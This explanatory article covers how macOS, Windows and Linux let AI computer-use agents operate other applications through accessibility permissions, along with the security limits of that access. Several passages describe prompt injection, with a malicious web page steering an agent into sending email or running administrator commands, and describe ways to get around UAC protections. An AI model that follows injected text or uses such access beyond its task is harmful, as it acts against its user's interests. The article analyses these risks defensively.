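# Operating-system accessibility permissions for AI agents

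## What are accessibility permissions, and why do AI agents ask for them?

An accessibility permission is an operating-system setting that lets one program read and operate the windows of other programs. It exists for assistive technology, which is software or hardware that lets disabled people use a computer. For example, a screen reader reads the screen aloud to a blind user, and voice control turns spoken commands into clicks. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a computer-use agent for the Mac, an AI system that carries out tasks by reading the screen and operating applications as a person would. These agents need much the same access as a screen reader, and they request it through the same setting.

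### What a screen reader has to be able to do

Suppose a blind woman wants to email a colleague that she will be late on Friday. When she opens a new message, the mail program moves the keyboard focus to the address field. Her screen reader has to detect the move, find out that the control is an empty text field labelled "To", and say so aloud. The same thing happens when she tabs to the message body. If she types on an ordinary keyboard, her letters go straight to the mail program, but if she dictates or writes on a braille keyboard, assistive software has to put the text into the field. When she gives the command to activate the "Send" button, the screen reader presses it. If a toolbar icon has no label, or the message she is answering contains a photograph of a printed notice, the screen reader has nothing to speak unless it captures that part of the screen and recognises the text in the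 picture.

Apart from the screen capture, all of this goes through an accessibility API, the operating-system interface through which one program reads and operates the controls of another. On Windows the current one is UI Automation; Apple's is simply the Accessibility API. Through it an application exposes each window as an accessibility tree: a structured list of the window's controls, with their roles, names, values and available actions. For the message to Maria the tree might look like this:

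```
ROLE            NAME             VALUE                           ACTION
dialog          "Send message"
  text field    "To"             "maria@example.org"             set value
  text field    "Subject"        "Friday"                        set value
  text area     "Message"        "I will be ten minutes late."   set value
  button        "Send"                                           press
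  button        "Cancel"                                         press
```

Real trees hold more than this, including whether a control is enabled, whether it has the focus, and where it sits on the screen.

Assistive software can press the "Send" button in a mail program in two ways. It can invoke the button's press action, called AXPress on a Mac, and the mail program responds as if someone had pressed the button. Or it can generate synthetic input, which is key presses and mouse events produced by a program. A synthetic click goes to a point on the screen, so it lands on whatever is there when it arrives.

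The woman's screen reader needs the same access to every application she uses, not just the mail program. She will also want to use her browser, her bank's website and the system settings, and she would be stuck if the screen reader stopped speaking in any of them.

### How an agent operates a computer

A computer-use agent runs in a loop of observing, choosing and acting. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* describes a version in which a developer's program first sends the model the user's goal and a screenshot. The model sends back a function call for one action, such as a click or some typing. Code on the user's side executes it. A new screenshot then goes back to the model and the loop restarts, according to Google's description, quoted by 9to5Google. To write to Maria, an agent might click "New message", type the address, type the text and click "Send", checking a new screenshot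 between steps.

In this arrangement, the model returns a description of an action, such as a click, and an ordinary program on the user's machine turns that description into synthetic input. That program is what needs the permission, and once it has it, it can carry out any action the model returns, including unwise ones.

On a Mac, an agent usually asks for two permissions. *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Anthropic's documentation for running its Claude model from a command line, lists Accessibility, which lets Claude click, type and scroll, and Screen Recording, which lets it see the screen. An agent that works only from screenshots and never reads the accessibility tree therefore still has to ask for Accessibility, because it cannot click without it. Claude first tries a dedicated connection to the service, then a shell command, then a browser extension. It takes over the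 screen only when none of these applies, because screen control is the broadest and slowest method.

### Screenshots against the tree

An agent can observe a window through a screenshot, the accessibility tree, or both. Screenshots work on anything a person can see, even if the developer did nothing to support accessibility, but the model has to work out everything else from the image. A screenshot may show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to an enabled button or how to tell that pressing it worked. The model also has to give coordinates, and a small error can make a click miss its target. Shrinking the screenshot also removes detail. Anthropic reduces one from a 16-inch MacBook Pro from 3456×2234 pixels to roughly 1372×887, which leaves less than a sixth of the pixels, and advises users to enlarge any text that becomes too small for Claude to read.

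The tree removes most of that guessing. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) describes a prototype for Windows that turns UI Automation data into short text records. A Notepad window becomes an entry with an identifier (A2), the role "Document", the name "Text editor", the value "hello" and four numbers for its position. To write in it, the model returns an instruction to type a given text into A2, and the software finds the place. LUMOS can also look up which control lies at a given point on the screen. The model chooses one action per turn from a short list (click, drag, type, replace text, press a key, open an application, finish, and a few others), and the user must confirm risky steps such as sending or deleting.

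The model still made mistakes when it knew exactly where the text box was. In early runs, it typed the user's instruction into Notepad instead of writing the requested essay, and it added corrections to the end of a text instead of replacing the faulty part. Thota built fixes for both problems. The paper includes a plan for comparing LUMOS with screenshot-based agents but no benchmark results, so it shows that the design can run but not how much the accessibility tree helps.

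*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), which appeared a month later, in July, reports measurements. Tactile is a set of tools that an existing agent can call. It looks for a target in the accessibility tree first, then uses text recognition on the screenshot if the tree doesn't help, and otherwise relies on the model to interpret the screenshot. After each action that changes something, it observes again to check the result. Liu and colleagues tested it on Mac tasks in the style of the macOSWorld benchmark and counted a task as a success if the agent finished it within 100 steps.

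| Agent and tasks | Without Tactile | With Tactile |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex, all graded tasks | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Codex, tasks with useful trees | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Codex, tasks with poor trees | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| Codex, 96-task subset (best of three settings) | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code, same subset | 33.3% | 43.8% |
| OpenCode, same subset | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Goose, same subset | 41.7% | 43.8% |

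The last four rows deserve much less weight than the first three. For each task in the subset, Liu and colleagues took the best result from three settings, one of which was the plain agent without Tactile. The resulting score cannot fall below the baseline, and the extra attempts would tend to raise it even if Tactile did nothing. They themselves call it an upper bound. For Goose, the difference is two tasks out of 96.

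The main Codex comparison is cleaner, but it is small. Its percentages are consistent with a set of about 150 tasks, which would give a single score a standard error of around four points. Among the tasks with poor trees, the gain would again be two tasks. Liu and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates. Still, the gain is largest where the trees are good, as one would expect if the tree were causing it. The tree probably helps a capable agent, but nobody has yet established by how much.

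Liu and colleagues describe several ways accessibility trees can fail. Some controls have a role but no name, so the agent can detect a button but can't tell what it does. Some windows appear as one large container with no useful detail. A tree can also be out of date or list actions that don't work reliably. In the video editor CapCut, the menus and dialogs appear properly in the tree, but the agent has to operate the timeline and trim handles visually. Size is another problem. When an agent scheduled a meeting in Zoom, the application started with 52 candidate controls after filtering, and the window had 468 elements once the date picker was open. Thota also reports duplicate controls, ambiguous names, and windows that change after the agent observes them but before it acts.

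Blind users have long lived with these faults, since an unlabelled button is as useless to a screen reader as it is to an agent. Liu and colleagues hope that developers who want agents to work in their software will now label their buttons. Agents built on the tree also need screenshots for the parts it leaves out, and agents built on screenshots also need Accessibility to click, so both kinds end up requesting both permissions.

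The accessibility tree can also include content that a screenshot doesn't show, so the permission can give an agent more than a view of the user's screen. Before Google's Gemini assistant could operate a Mac, Google's *Gemini for macOS* explained that Gemini uses what is visible in the foreground window, and that users should enable Accessibility if they wanted it to read full browser pages or every file in a shared local folder.

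### Products that ask for the access

Anthropic announced on 23 March 2026, in *Put Claude to work on your computer*, that Claude could point, click and navigate on a user's screen, as a research preview for paying subscribers. OpenAI later added a similar feature to Codex, an agent built mainly for programming. According to MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature*, Codex can read the accessibility tree of any open Mac application, whereas most rivals combine screen recording with some use of Apple's scripting language. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported that by 22 May users could send Codex a task from a phone and have it operate their applications while the Mac's screen is locked. Codex needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions to do this. According to heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls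 Mac even in locked state*, those two permissions let the app in principle do anything on the computer, although Codex asks which applications it may use.

Google announced computer use for the Gemini app on 19 November 2026 in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026). *Google's Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users' Behalf* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Bloomberg report, gives examples such as colour-grading photographs and preparing pictures of old clothes for a resale site. The feature is open to paying subscribers in the United States. Before the launch, 9to5Google expected Gemini to use screen access and Accessibility to see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard. *Google Gemini* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Gemini works in a separate background window, that the user chooses which applications it can use, and that important actions need explicit approval.

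### Why the breadth matters

Under the security principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task needs. A screen reader needs access to every application because its task involves all of them. An agent filling in one spreadsheet has far more access than it needs if it is given the same permission. The extra access increases the damage the agent could do if it makes a mistake or someone else manipulates it.

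A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. For example, a stranger with no key tells a hotel receptionist that he left his wallet in room 12, and the receptionist, trying to help, opens the door with a master key. On a computer, the deputy might be an AI agent with permission to operate every window, and the stranger might be whoever wrote the web page the agent is reading.

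An outsider could direct an agent through prompt injection, which is text placed in content the agent reads that it then follows as if it were an instruction. A new assistant would make a similar mistake if he were asked to go through the morning's post and paid a fraudulent invoice because the letter said "pay this today". A person can usually tell a letter from an order from the boss, but a language model receives both as input to the same process, and nothing guarantees that it will keep them apart. A screen reader would read the same malicious text aloud and leave a person to decide what to do about it. Anthropic has Claude check each action and flag possible injection from on-screen content, and it keeps the user's terminal window out of screenshots so that text there cannot feed back into the model. Its support pages still ask users to be "especially cautious with computer use", because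 Claude clicks and types directly, without the permission checks that apply to its other tools.

For years, Mac users have made a single decision about whether a program can control the computer through accessibility features. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* explains that such a program triggers an alert, and the user then turns its access on or off in the privacy settings. The guide warns that this also gives the program access to contacts, calendar and other information. The permission covers every application or none. Apple began to change this in November 2026, in test versions of macOS 27.3, and Nicolas reports that users will have to confirm additional kinds of access before an agent can work broadly on a Mac.

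Why has a single approval covered every application, and does it have to? The blind woman writing to Maria is a good reason to keep such a broad grant available, but her case doesn't justify giving it to an agent that only has to fill in one spreadsheet, unless an operating system has no workable way to limit the agent to that spreadsheet.

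## What does macOS allow an approved app to do?

On a Mac, one approval lets an app control every application because macOS checks which app is requesting control but not its target. Apple kept this design up to macOS 27.2.

macOS uses a system called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) to record which apps the user has allowed to use protected features and data. TCC took its present form in macOS 10.14, in 2018, according to *Permissions, privacy and TCC*, an explainer from the Mac blog The Eclectic Light Company. TCC's rules apply to each program separately, whereas ordinary file permissions apply to every program that tries to open the file. The rules depend on the user's consent, given by answering a prompt or turning on a switch, or on the user's intent, shown by choosing a particular item. For example, when a user chooses a file in the Open dialog, the app can open that file without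 any wider permission.

An app can get Accessibility access only through the user's consent. A user can give a text editor access to a single document in a protected folder, but macOS 27.2 has no way to limit an agent's Accessibility access to a single window.

### From the first check to the click

Suppose an agent has written the email to Maria in Apple's Mail and now has to press "Send". Its software makes roughly these calls:

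```
CALL                                                  RESULT
AXIsProcessTrustedWithOptions(prompt: true)           false, and macOS shows an alert
    (the user turns the agent on in System Settings)
AXIsProcessTrusted()                                  true
AXUIElementCreateApplication(Mail's process number)   the top of Mail's tree
AXUIElementCopyAttributeValue(..., "AXChildren")      the controls one level down
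AXUIElementPerformAction(Send button, "AXPress")      Mail sends the message
```

The first call returns true if the app already has Accessibility access. The alert is optional and is off by default in *axuielement 0.9.1*, a Rust library that provides these functions, so an app can check its status without interrupting the user.

TCC identifies the program that made the call by its code signature, its location on the disk and its bundle identifier, a name chosen by the developer, such as "ai.openclaw.mac". If TCC finds no matching approval, the function returns false. The user then has to turn on the app's switch in System Settings. According to Apple, some of these switches require administrator privileges.

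Once approved, the agent's software can move through Mail's accessibility tree from the application to the window to the button, read names and values along the way, and perform the button's press action. It can also post synthetic clicks and key presses with the function CGEventPost. Event taps let it receive the user's key presses and clicks in other programs, and some taps can change or discard that input.

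In this sequence, the agent's software identifies Mail only by a process number, which it supplies after the permission check. If it supplied the number for Messages instead, the same calls would work there without another prompt.

Automation programs relied on this access long before AI agents did. Keyboard Maestro is a program that automates repetitive tasks. Its help page *Accessibility Permission Problem* lists features that need the Accessibility permission, including selecting menu items, moving windows, pressing buttons and responding to typed abbreviations.

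The permission used to be even broader. Before version 10.9, released in 2013, a Mac had one accessibility setting for all programs, a developer recalls in *AXIsProcessTrustedWithOptions not prompting for permission*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. Apple then made users approve each program separately, but an approved program could still operate every app. The same developer found that macOS 10.13.3 didn't show the permission alert for apps in the sandbox, which limits the files an app can reach. Developers had to turn off that protection to use the safer way of asking for permission.

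### The permissions an agent may need

Accessibility is one of several permissions an agent may request. The descriptions below draw on Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac*, which predates macOS 27.

| Permission | What an approved app can do | Can the user choose the target apps? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Accessibility | Read and operate the controls of other apps | No, up to 27.2 |
| Screen & System Audio Recording | Record the screen and sound, or sound alone | No, but the system picker offers another route |
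| Input Monitoring | Observe the keyboard, mouse and trackpad while the user works in other apps | No |
| Automation | Send commands to another app | Yes, with an approval for each pair of apps |
| Full Disk Access | Read all files, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, Time Machine backups and some administrative settings | No, it covers the whole disk up to 27.2 |

An agent that operates a spreadsheet by clicking has little need for Input Monitoring, except perhaps to detect when the user starts using the mouse again. Full Disk Access matters more for agents that also run commands on files.

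TCC keeps separate records for these permissions, including one for posting events. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, checks Accessibility, Event Posting and Screen Recording individually before it tries to control a Mac. OpenClaw's *macOS permissions* explains that an agent with only some of these permissions may be able to take screenshots but fail to click. If a permission is missing, OpenClaw stops the command, shows the user which one it needs, and waits for confirmation before trying again.

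The permissions are less separate than the list in System Settings suggests. In *How to make app appear in Input Monitoring permissions list*, a developer describes an app that could not set up an event tap to listen to the keyboard until the user granted it Accessibility. Even then, the app might still not appear in the Input Monitoring list, so a user who checked only that list could miss an app that can monitor her typing.

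### Automation asks about each pair of apps

The Automation permission also lets one app control another, but the user approves each pair of apps separately. The first time one app tries to control another, macOS shows a dialog that names both, and the user clicks Allow or Don't Allow. The controlling app sends commands called Apple Events, which AppleScript also uses. Apple's *Mac User Guide* gives the example of an app that uses Reminders to create a reminder about a calendar event.

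C-Command, which makes the disk-image program DropDMG, shows its customers where macOS stores their answers to permission prompts. The Automation settings list DropDMG, with a separate switch for each app it tries to control. If a customer clicks Don't Allow by accident, macOS saves the refusal and may not show the prompt again, so she has to turn the switch on herself.

An agent that uses Automation needs a separate approval for each app it controls, so approval for Reminders does not apply to Mail. A single Accessibility approval covers every app on the machine.

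Apple's descriptions don't make the difference between Accessibility and Automation clear. Apple says Automation lets apps "access and control other apps", which sounds at least as broad as Accessibility, described as letting them "run scripts and system commands". Tsai (2026), a Mac developer, complains about the overlap in *System & App Protection Override*. He found it hard to tell which kind of control a new setting in macOS 27.3 referred to, since the Automation settings also use the word "control". He describes the old Accessibility permission as "not per-target-app".

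Since 2018, macOS has been able to record approvals for pairs of apps through the Automation permission. Automation can't be used for everything, because it only works where the target app's developer has provided commands for other programs to call, and many apps have few or none. Accessibility works with almost anything that has a window. Automation approvals are also coarse, so an app approved to control Mail can send a message as well as count unread ones.

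### Seeing the screen

The Screen Recording permission lets an app capture whatever is on the display, including notifications and windows unrelated to its task, but doesn't let it click anything. The permission can also cover the sound the Mac is playing, and a user can limit an app to the sound alone, according to Apple's *Mac User Guide*.

Apple has tried to keep users aware of the screen recording permission by asking about it repeatedly. While testing macOS Sequoia (version 15) in 2024, it showed a weekly prompt for each app with access. Testers disliked this, and Apple made the prompt monthly, with a button labelled "Allow For One Month", as *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024) reported. A few weeks after the release, Apple reduced the prompts again in version 15.1 for people who regularly used an app and had already accepted the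 risk, according to *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024).

Some remote-control programs need to capture the screen when nobody is at the Mac to answer a prompt. Apple offers them an entitlement, a capability that Apple approves and the developer writes into the app's code signature. *Public API to silently query "Remote Desktop" TCC authorization status* describes this entitlement and a newer privacy category called "Remote Desktop". Its writer, a developer, had found no way to check an app's status in that category without triggering another prompt.

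macOS also has a narrower option, the window picker, which the Sequoia prompt mentions when it warns that an app wants to "bypass the system private window picker and directly access your screen and audio". The picker is a panel displayed by macOS. The user selects a window, an app or a whole display, and the requesting app receives only images of that selection. Making the selection grants the permission, as choosing a file does in the Open dialog.

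An agent working on one spreadsheet could use the picker to capture only that spreadsheet's window. This would keep private messages and malicious instructions in other windows out of its screenshots. But the agent also needs Accessibility permission to click, and that permission lets its software read the text of every other window through the accessibility tree. The picker therefore limits what an agent sees when its software works as intended, but it protects much less against software that is faulty or under someone else's control.

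In 2024, Apple asked users every month whether an app should still be able to see their screen, but an app that could operate the entire computer kept its access indefinitely after one approval.

### Which program holds the approval

macOS ties each approval to an app's identity. According to OpenClaw's developers, it treats an app as new if its signature, bundle identifier or location changes. They tell users to keep the app in one place and developers to sign every build with an Apple certificate. A makeshift signature gives each build a new identity, so macOS no longer applies the earlier approvals.

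macOS should not treat an update from the same developer as a new program. It recognises updates using a designated requirement, a rule that later versions must satisfy to count as the same code. In *User TCC DB inaccessible for CI setups*, an Apple support engineer told developers that approvals they prepare in advance work only for programs with a stable designated requirement. The matching can still fail. According to OpenClaw, an app's Accessibility switch can show as on while the approval belongs to an older build, and the user then has to remove the app from the list and add it again. The user may also have to restart the app, because macOS can keep the old permission result in a running program's memory.

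These checks make it hard for a malicious program to pass itself off as an approved one, but they identify the program file, not the instructions it carries out. This matters most for shared runtimes, which are general-purpose programs that run other people's code. Node, for example, runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and many developer tools and agents are JavaScript packages that run on it. If a user lets one of these packages control her Mac, System Settings may list it only as "node".

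OpenClaw warns that if a user approves Node, any package launched through the same copy of Node may inherit the access. Suppose a user approves Node so that an agent can fill in forms, and later installs an unrelated package that renames photographs. When she runs the package, macOS applies the permission she gave Node, so the photo tool can operate her email too. OpenClaw advises against approving Node unless the user trusts every script and package she launches with it. It recommends removing Node's entry and instead approving a signed app or helper with its own bundle identifier.

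Command-line tools have no windows in which to ask for consent, so macOS traces each one back to the app responsible for it and applies that app's privacy settings. The Eclectic Light Company calls this an attribution chain. Its article *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) gives the example of "keyindexer", a tool that searches documents for keywords. If an indexing app runs the tool, that app has to get the user's consent, but if the user runs it from Terminal, the program for typing commands, the tool depends on Terminal's access. Many people therefore give Terminal Full Disk Access, which then applies to every command they run there.

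An agent can have different permissions depending on how it starts. According to OpenClaw, a command that needs local network access can work from Terminal but fail when OpenClaw's background service runs it.

A well-packaged agent's signature can show that Anthropic or OpenAI built the app that does the clicking, but it doesn't cover the model's decisions about what to click while the app is running.

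### What changed in macOS 27

macOS 27, named Golden Gate, arrived in September 2026 with several changes to these permissions. One of them protects the records themselves. macOS keeps a TCC database for the whole system and another for each user, and the user's database used to sit among her other application files. An attacker with Full Disk Access could edit it and approve further access without asking her. Apple moved it to a protected location, a change that a writer quoted by Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, called "a great move". A reader of the blog replied that the database is still editable on a Mac whose owner has turned off System Integrity Protection, which guards macOS's own files.

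The move broke some legitimate software. Backup programs had been checking whether they had Full Disk Access by trying to open the database. In *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, a backup developer reports that the attempt now fails even when the user has granted access. An Apple engineer replied that there is no general way to check and suggested trying to read a few important files instead. Teams that test apps on virtual Macs had been filling in the database ahead of time to avoid prompts. Apple advised them to approve the app once by hand and then copy that machine.

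A second change affects companies that manage their employees' Macs remotely. They used to be able to install a configuration profile, a file of settings, that gave an app Accessibility access without the employee doing anything. According to *WWDC26 app management updates*, Apple deprecated this method in macOS 26.2 and removed it in macOS 27. Its replacement shows the employee a single prompt when the app first opens. The prompt lists all the permissions the company wants, with the company's name and reasons, and Allow is the default button. An employee who chooses Not Now gets the usual separate prompts instead.

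Administrators of security software objected. In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, one complained that employees could now disable security tools without anyone noticing, so the company would have to build its own system to detect it. Makers of background programs had a more basic problem because their software has no window to show a prompt in. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, one team reported that employees could turn the permission off, and an Apple engineer replied, "We really want the user to be in control here."

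The tests in that thread don't entirely match Apple's description. On the fifth beta, one team found that macOS accepted the old profiles but ignored them, while another found that the profiles worked on a freshly erased Mac. After the sixth beta, a developer reported that the profiles granted Accessibility as before, except that employees could now switch it off and on. Microsoft (2026) described the change the same way in an August warning to customers who use its data-protection software. A company can clearly no longer lock the permission on, but whether it can still grant the permission silently seems to have depended on the beta.

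A company may still be able to install an AI agent on every employee's Mac and give it control in advance, but employees can now take that control away. The new prompt gives them less choice than it appears to, because few people will refuse a request that carries their employer's name and has Allow already selected.

The most visible change was the Accessibility setting's new name, "Device Control and Data Access". Administrators began seeing prompts for it in August, during the fifth beta, as dmccluskey (2026) reported in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5*. In macOS 27.2, Apple warns that an app with this permission can read the user's email and send email in the user's name, change contacts and photos, track what the user types and which websites they visit, capture the screen, and "control any app on your Mac". *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett,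 2026) reproduces the wording from a 9to5Mac report.

This description is much more accurate than "run scripts and system commands". A person who thought she was letting an agent click a few buttons would now learn that it could also read her email, because control of the screen extends that far. But she would still have only one switch, so she could either accept everything the warning listed or refuse the agent altogether.

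TCC still recorded Accessibility and permission to post events separately, although the user saw only one setting. One developer in the device-management thread had a program that already had Accessibility permission and could read other apps' controls. When it tried to create an event tap, macOS still showed the new "Device Control and Data Access" prompt. The prompt stopped appearing once the developer changed the company's profile to let the program post events.

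Apple is dividing that setting in macOS 27.3. In a notice to developers, quoted in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), Apple promises that every permission users have already granted will remain in effect. An agent approved under 27.2 will therefore still be able to operate every app on the user's Mac after the update, unless the user changes the permission in System Settings.

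## Which programs may operate other windows on Windows and Linux?

On Windows, an ordinary program needs no permission to read and operate the windows of other ordinary programs. Windows has no equivalent of the Mac's Accessibility setting, so a user who installs an agent may never be asked whether it can control her other apps. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026) says that a user sets up OpenAI's Codex by installing a plugin and keeping the target application visible on the desktop, without granting either of the permissions that Codex needs on a Mac.

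On Linux, any program can watch and operate the others under X11, the older display system. The newer one, Wayland, blocks this, but Linux's accessibility interface doesn't go through Wayland and has its own, looser rules.

### Pressing a button through UI Automation

UI Automation, the Windows accessibility API, represents each control as an object called an element, with properties such as its name and control type. The elements form a single tree with the desktop at its root, according to Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview*, so a program can start there and work down into any application's windows. UI Automation also hides differences between interface toolkits. For example, the caption of an old-style Windows button and the alternative text of an image on a web page both appear as the property "Name".

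An element's control patterns determine what a program can do with it. A control pattern is a set of properties and methods for one kind of behaviour. A button normally supports the Invoke pattern, which lets a program press it. A text field supports the Value pattern, which exposes its text and, according to Microsoft's *UI Automation Properties Overview*, whether other programs can change it. One control can have several patterns. A combo box, for example, has one for opening and closing its list and another for choosing an item.

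Suppose an agent is writing the email to Maria on a Windows computer. Its software makes roughly these calls:

```
CALL                                          RESULT
GetRootElement()                              the desktop
FindFirst(children, Name = "Send message")    the message window
FindFirst(descendants, Name = "Message")      the text area
    ValuePattern.SetValue("I will be ...")    the text appears
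FindFirst(descendants, Name = "Send")         the "Send" button
    InvokePattern.Invoke()                    the program sends the message
```

Unlike macOS, Windows does not check whether the user has approved an agent before it operates other windows. Without that approval, the agent's software can ask UI Automation to notify it when something changes, such as the keyboard focus, and can produce synthetic input with the SendInput function.

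### Integrity levels

Windows stops some programs from operating others based on their rank. Before Windows Vista, which came out in 2007, any program on a user's desktop could control any window there. Google Project Zero (2026), a team that looks for security flaws, describes how attackers exploited this. In what was called a shatter attack, a program with few rights could operate a window displayed by a powerful system service and gain the service's powers.

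Windows Vista gave every running program an integrity level, a rank that Windows compares when one program tries to affect another. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* lists the main levels. The examples below come from that document and Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*.

| Integrity level | What runs there |
| :- | :- |
| Low | A few programs that handle untrusted content, such as Internet Explorer in its Protected Mode |
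| Medium | Almost everything a user starts, including the Windows shell |
| High | Programs the user has chosen to run as administrator |
| System | Windows services |

Windows gives an administrator two sets of credentials when she signs in, so her account type alone doesn't determine a program's integrity level. Almost all her programs get the ordinary set and run at medium integrity. A program gets the full set, and runs at high integrity, only after she approves an elevation prompt from User Account Control (UAC), the Windows feature that controls when programs gain administrator rights.

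User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) applies these levels to windows. A medium program can't send synthetic input to a high one, post commands to its windows, or attach hooks to monitor it or load code into it. A high program can do all of this to a medium one.

Programs often get no notice that UIPI has blocked them. If UIPI blocks a window message, Windows reports success and discards the message. If it blocks SendInput, the call fails, but neither the return value nor the error code identifies UIPI as the cause, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*. An agent that relied on the reported result could treat a setting in an administrator's window as changed when it was not, so it needs a new screenshot to check.

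The isolation is also incomplete. Programs at all integrity levels share the clipboard and the screen, so an agent's screenshots can include an administrator's window that the agent can't click. A medium-integrity program can also draw over a high-integrity program's window, which could mislead the user. Some older read-only messages, such as a request for a window's text, generally get through too, although a medium-integrity program can't use UI Automation on that window.

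UIPI does not restrict interaction between programs of the same rank. Microsoft states that medium applications can interact with one another without restriction. The agent normally runs at medium, as do the browser, the mail program, the spreadsheet and the password manager's window.

Integrity levels work well for keeping ordinary programs from operating administrative ones, but a user can't use them to let an agent operate her spreadsheet and not her email. An agent running at low integrity couldn't send input to any of her ordinary applications, so it would be useless for office work, while one running at medium can operate all of them. She could protect the mail program by running it as administrator, but then a flaw in that program would put the whole computer at risk.

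### UIAccess, the exception for assistive technology

User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) stopped screen readers running at medium integrity level from reading or operating programs that the user had started as administrator. To solve this, Microsoft created UIAccess, a flag that lets an assistive program bypass most of UIPI.

Windows sets the flag only if the program meets three conditions:

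- Its manifest, a file of settings built into the program, requests UIAccess.
- It has a digital signature that leads back to a certificate authority the computer trusts.
- It sits in a folder that only administrators can change, such as Program Files.

An administrator can turn off the folder requirement, but Windows still checks the program's signature, according to Microsoft's *Only elevate UIAccess applications that are installed in secure locations*. Without the folder requirement, malicious software running at medium integrity could replace the approved program's files with its own.

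A UIAccess program can bring any window to the front, keep its own window above all others, send input to any application window, and read the user's keyboard input at every integrity level. If an administrator starts the program, it runs at high integrity. If a standard user starts it, Windows runs it just above medium integrity, which stops ordinary programs from tampering with it.

Sources disagree about which windows a UIAccess program can access when a standard user starts it. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* states that it can't access high-integrity windows. The design document for integrity levels says it can operate any application window, and Google Project Zero likewise reports that it can send messages to an administrator's program, though it can't inject code. Project Zero studied how Windows implements the feature, so its account is probably more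 reliable. A company deciding whether to install a UIAccess program should assume that it can operate administrator windows whoever starts it.

Windows doesn't show a consent prompt when a UIAccess program starts, because a user might need that program to answer the prompt. The user, or whoever manages the computer, normally has to approve the installation into Program Files, but that prompt doesn't explain that the program will be able to control every other window.

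Microsoft tells developers to use UIAccess only for assistive technology. An AI agent that fills in expense forms for a sighted office worker would break that rule but could still pass all the checks, because Windows checks the program's signature, folder and manifest and can't check its purpose. The signature doesn't require Microsoft's approval. Project Zero points out that any trusted code-signing certificate will do, whereas Apple has to approve an entitlement before a developer can use it.

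The exception has also been a weak point in Windows security. Project Zero tested Administrator Protection, a Windows 11 feature that runs administrative tasks under a separate hidden account, and found nine ways around it before its release. Five came from how Windows handled UIAccess. Microsoft fixed all nine, and on computers with the feature, UIAccess programs no longer run under the user's ordinary account. But Administrator Protection is off by default, according to Brink's *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, and Microsoft was still reintroducing it in test versions during 2026.

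### The secure desktop

By default, Windows shows elevation prompts on the secure desktop so that other programs can't click "Yes" on them. Only trusted processes running as SYSTEM, the account Windows uses for its own services, can run on this separate desktop. The screen dims, and the user has to answer the prompt before she can continue. Without the secure desktop, according to Microsoft's *Switch to the secure desktop when prompting for elevation*, malicious software could, for example, hide the real mouse pointer and show a fake one a short distance away, so that a user who thought she was clicking elsewhere would click the button that allows the program to run.

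UIAccess doesn't give a program access to the secure desktop. A screen reader can read the prompt aloud only if Windows starts a copy of it there under the SYSTEM account.

Users and administrators can weaken this protection. Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* describes a slider with four positions. One position still shows the prompts, but on the ordinary desktop and without dimming it. A separate setting, off by default, lets UIAccess programs move a standard user's prompts to the ordinary desktop. According to Microsoft's *Allow UIAccess applications to prompt for elevation without using the secure desktop*, this setting is mainly for remote support, where a technician on another computer has to see the prompt and enter a password.

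The slider's lowest position, "Never notify", is worse for someone running an agent. If she is an administrator, Windows approves every elevation request without a prompt, so the agent could start a program with full rights and nobody would have to click anything.

### Three windows, two agents

Suppose an administrator has three windows open on a Windows computer with the default settings: a browser, a console (a window for typing commands) that she started as administrator, and an elevation prompt for approving an installer's changes. She also has an ordinary agent and one with UIAccess.

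| Window | Ordinary agent (medium) | UIAccess agent (high) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Browser (medium) | Can read and operate it | Can read and operate it |
| Administrator console (high) | May see it in a screenshot; can't read it through UI Automation, click or type | Can read and operate it |
| Elevation prompt (secure desktop) | Can't see or operate it | Can't see or operate it |

UIAccess matters most for the console. She has already approved the console's elevation prompt, so Windows doesn't show another when someone types a command into it. If the UIAccess agent follows a prompt injection on a malicious web page, it can type a command into the console and run it with administrator rights. The ordinary agent couldn't type into the console, but it could still open her webmail and send messages in her name, which for many people would be more serious.

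Even if she had moved the prompt to the ordinary desktop, the ordinary agent couldn't have clicked it, because the prompt runs at a higher level. The UIAccess agent probably could have. Microsoft says such programs can exchange information with elevation prompts, although its guidance for assistive technology rules out access to anything at the system level.

### What Windows has started to ask about

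Microsoft is adding more permission prompts to Windows, but it hasn't announced one for controlling other windows. Its *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026) promised that Windows would, like a phone, ask before an app installed other software or used sensitive resources such as files, the camera or the microphone. It also said that AI agents would have to be more transparent about what they do.

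In August, testers received part of this in an experimental version of Windows 11, which let users allow or deny individual desktop programs, such as Chrome and Steam, access to the camera, the microphone and their location. Previously, all desktop programs shared one switch for each (Windows Latest, *Windows 11 is getting a major privacy upgrade*, 2026). The new switches could stop an agent from listening through the microphone, but not from reading a user's email off the screen and replying to it.

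Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes how developers can put an agent in a separate Windows session, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices; however, agents don't have to run there.

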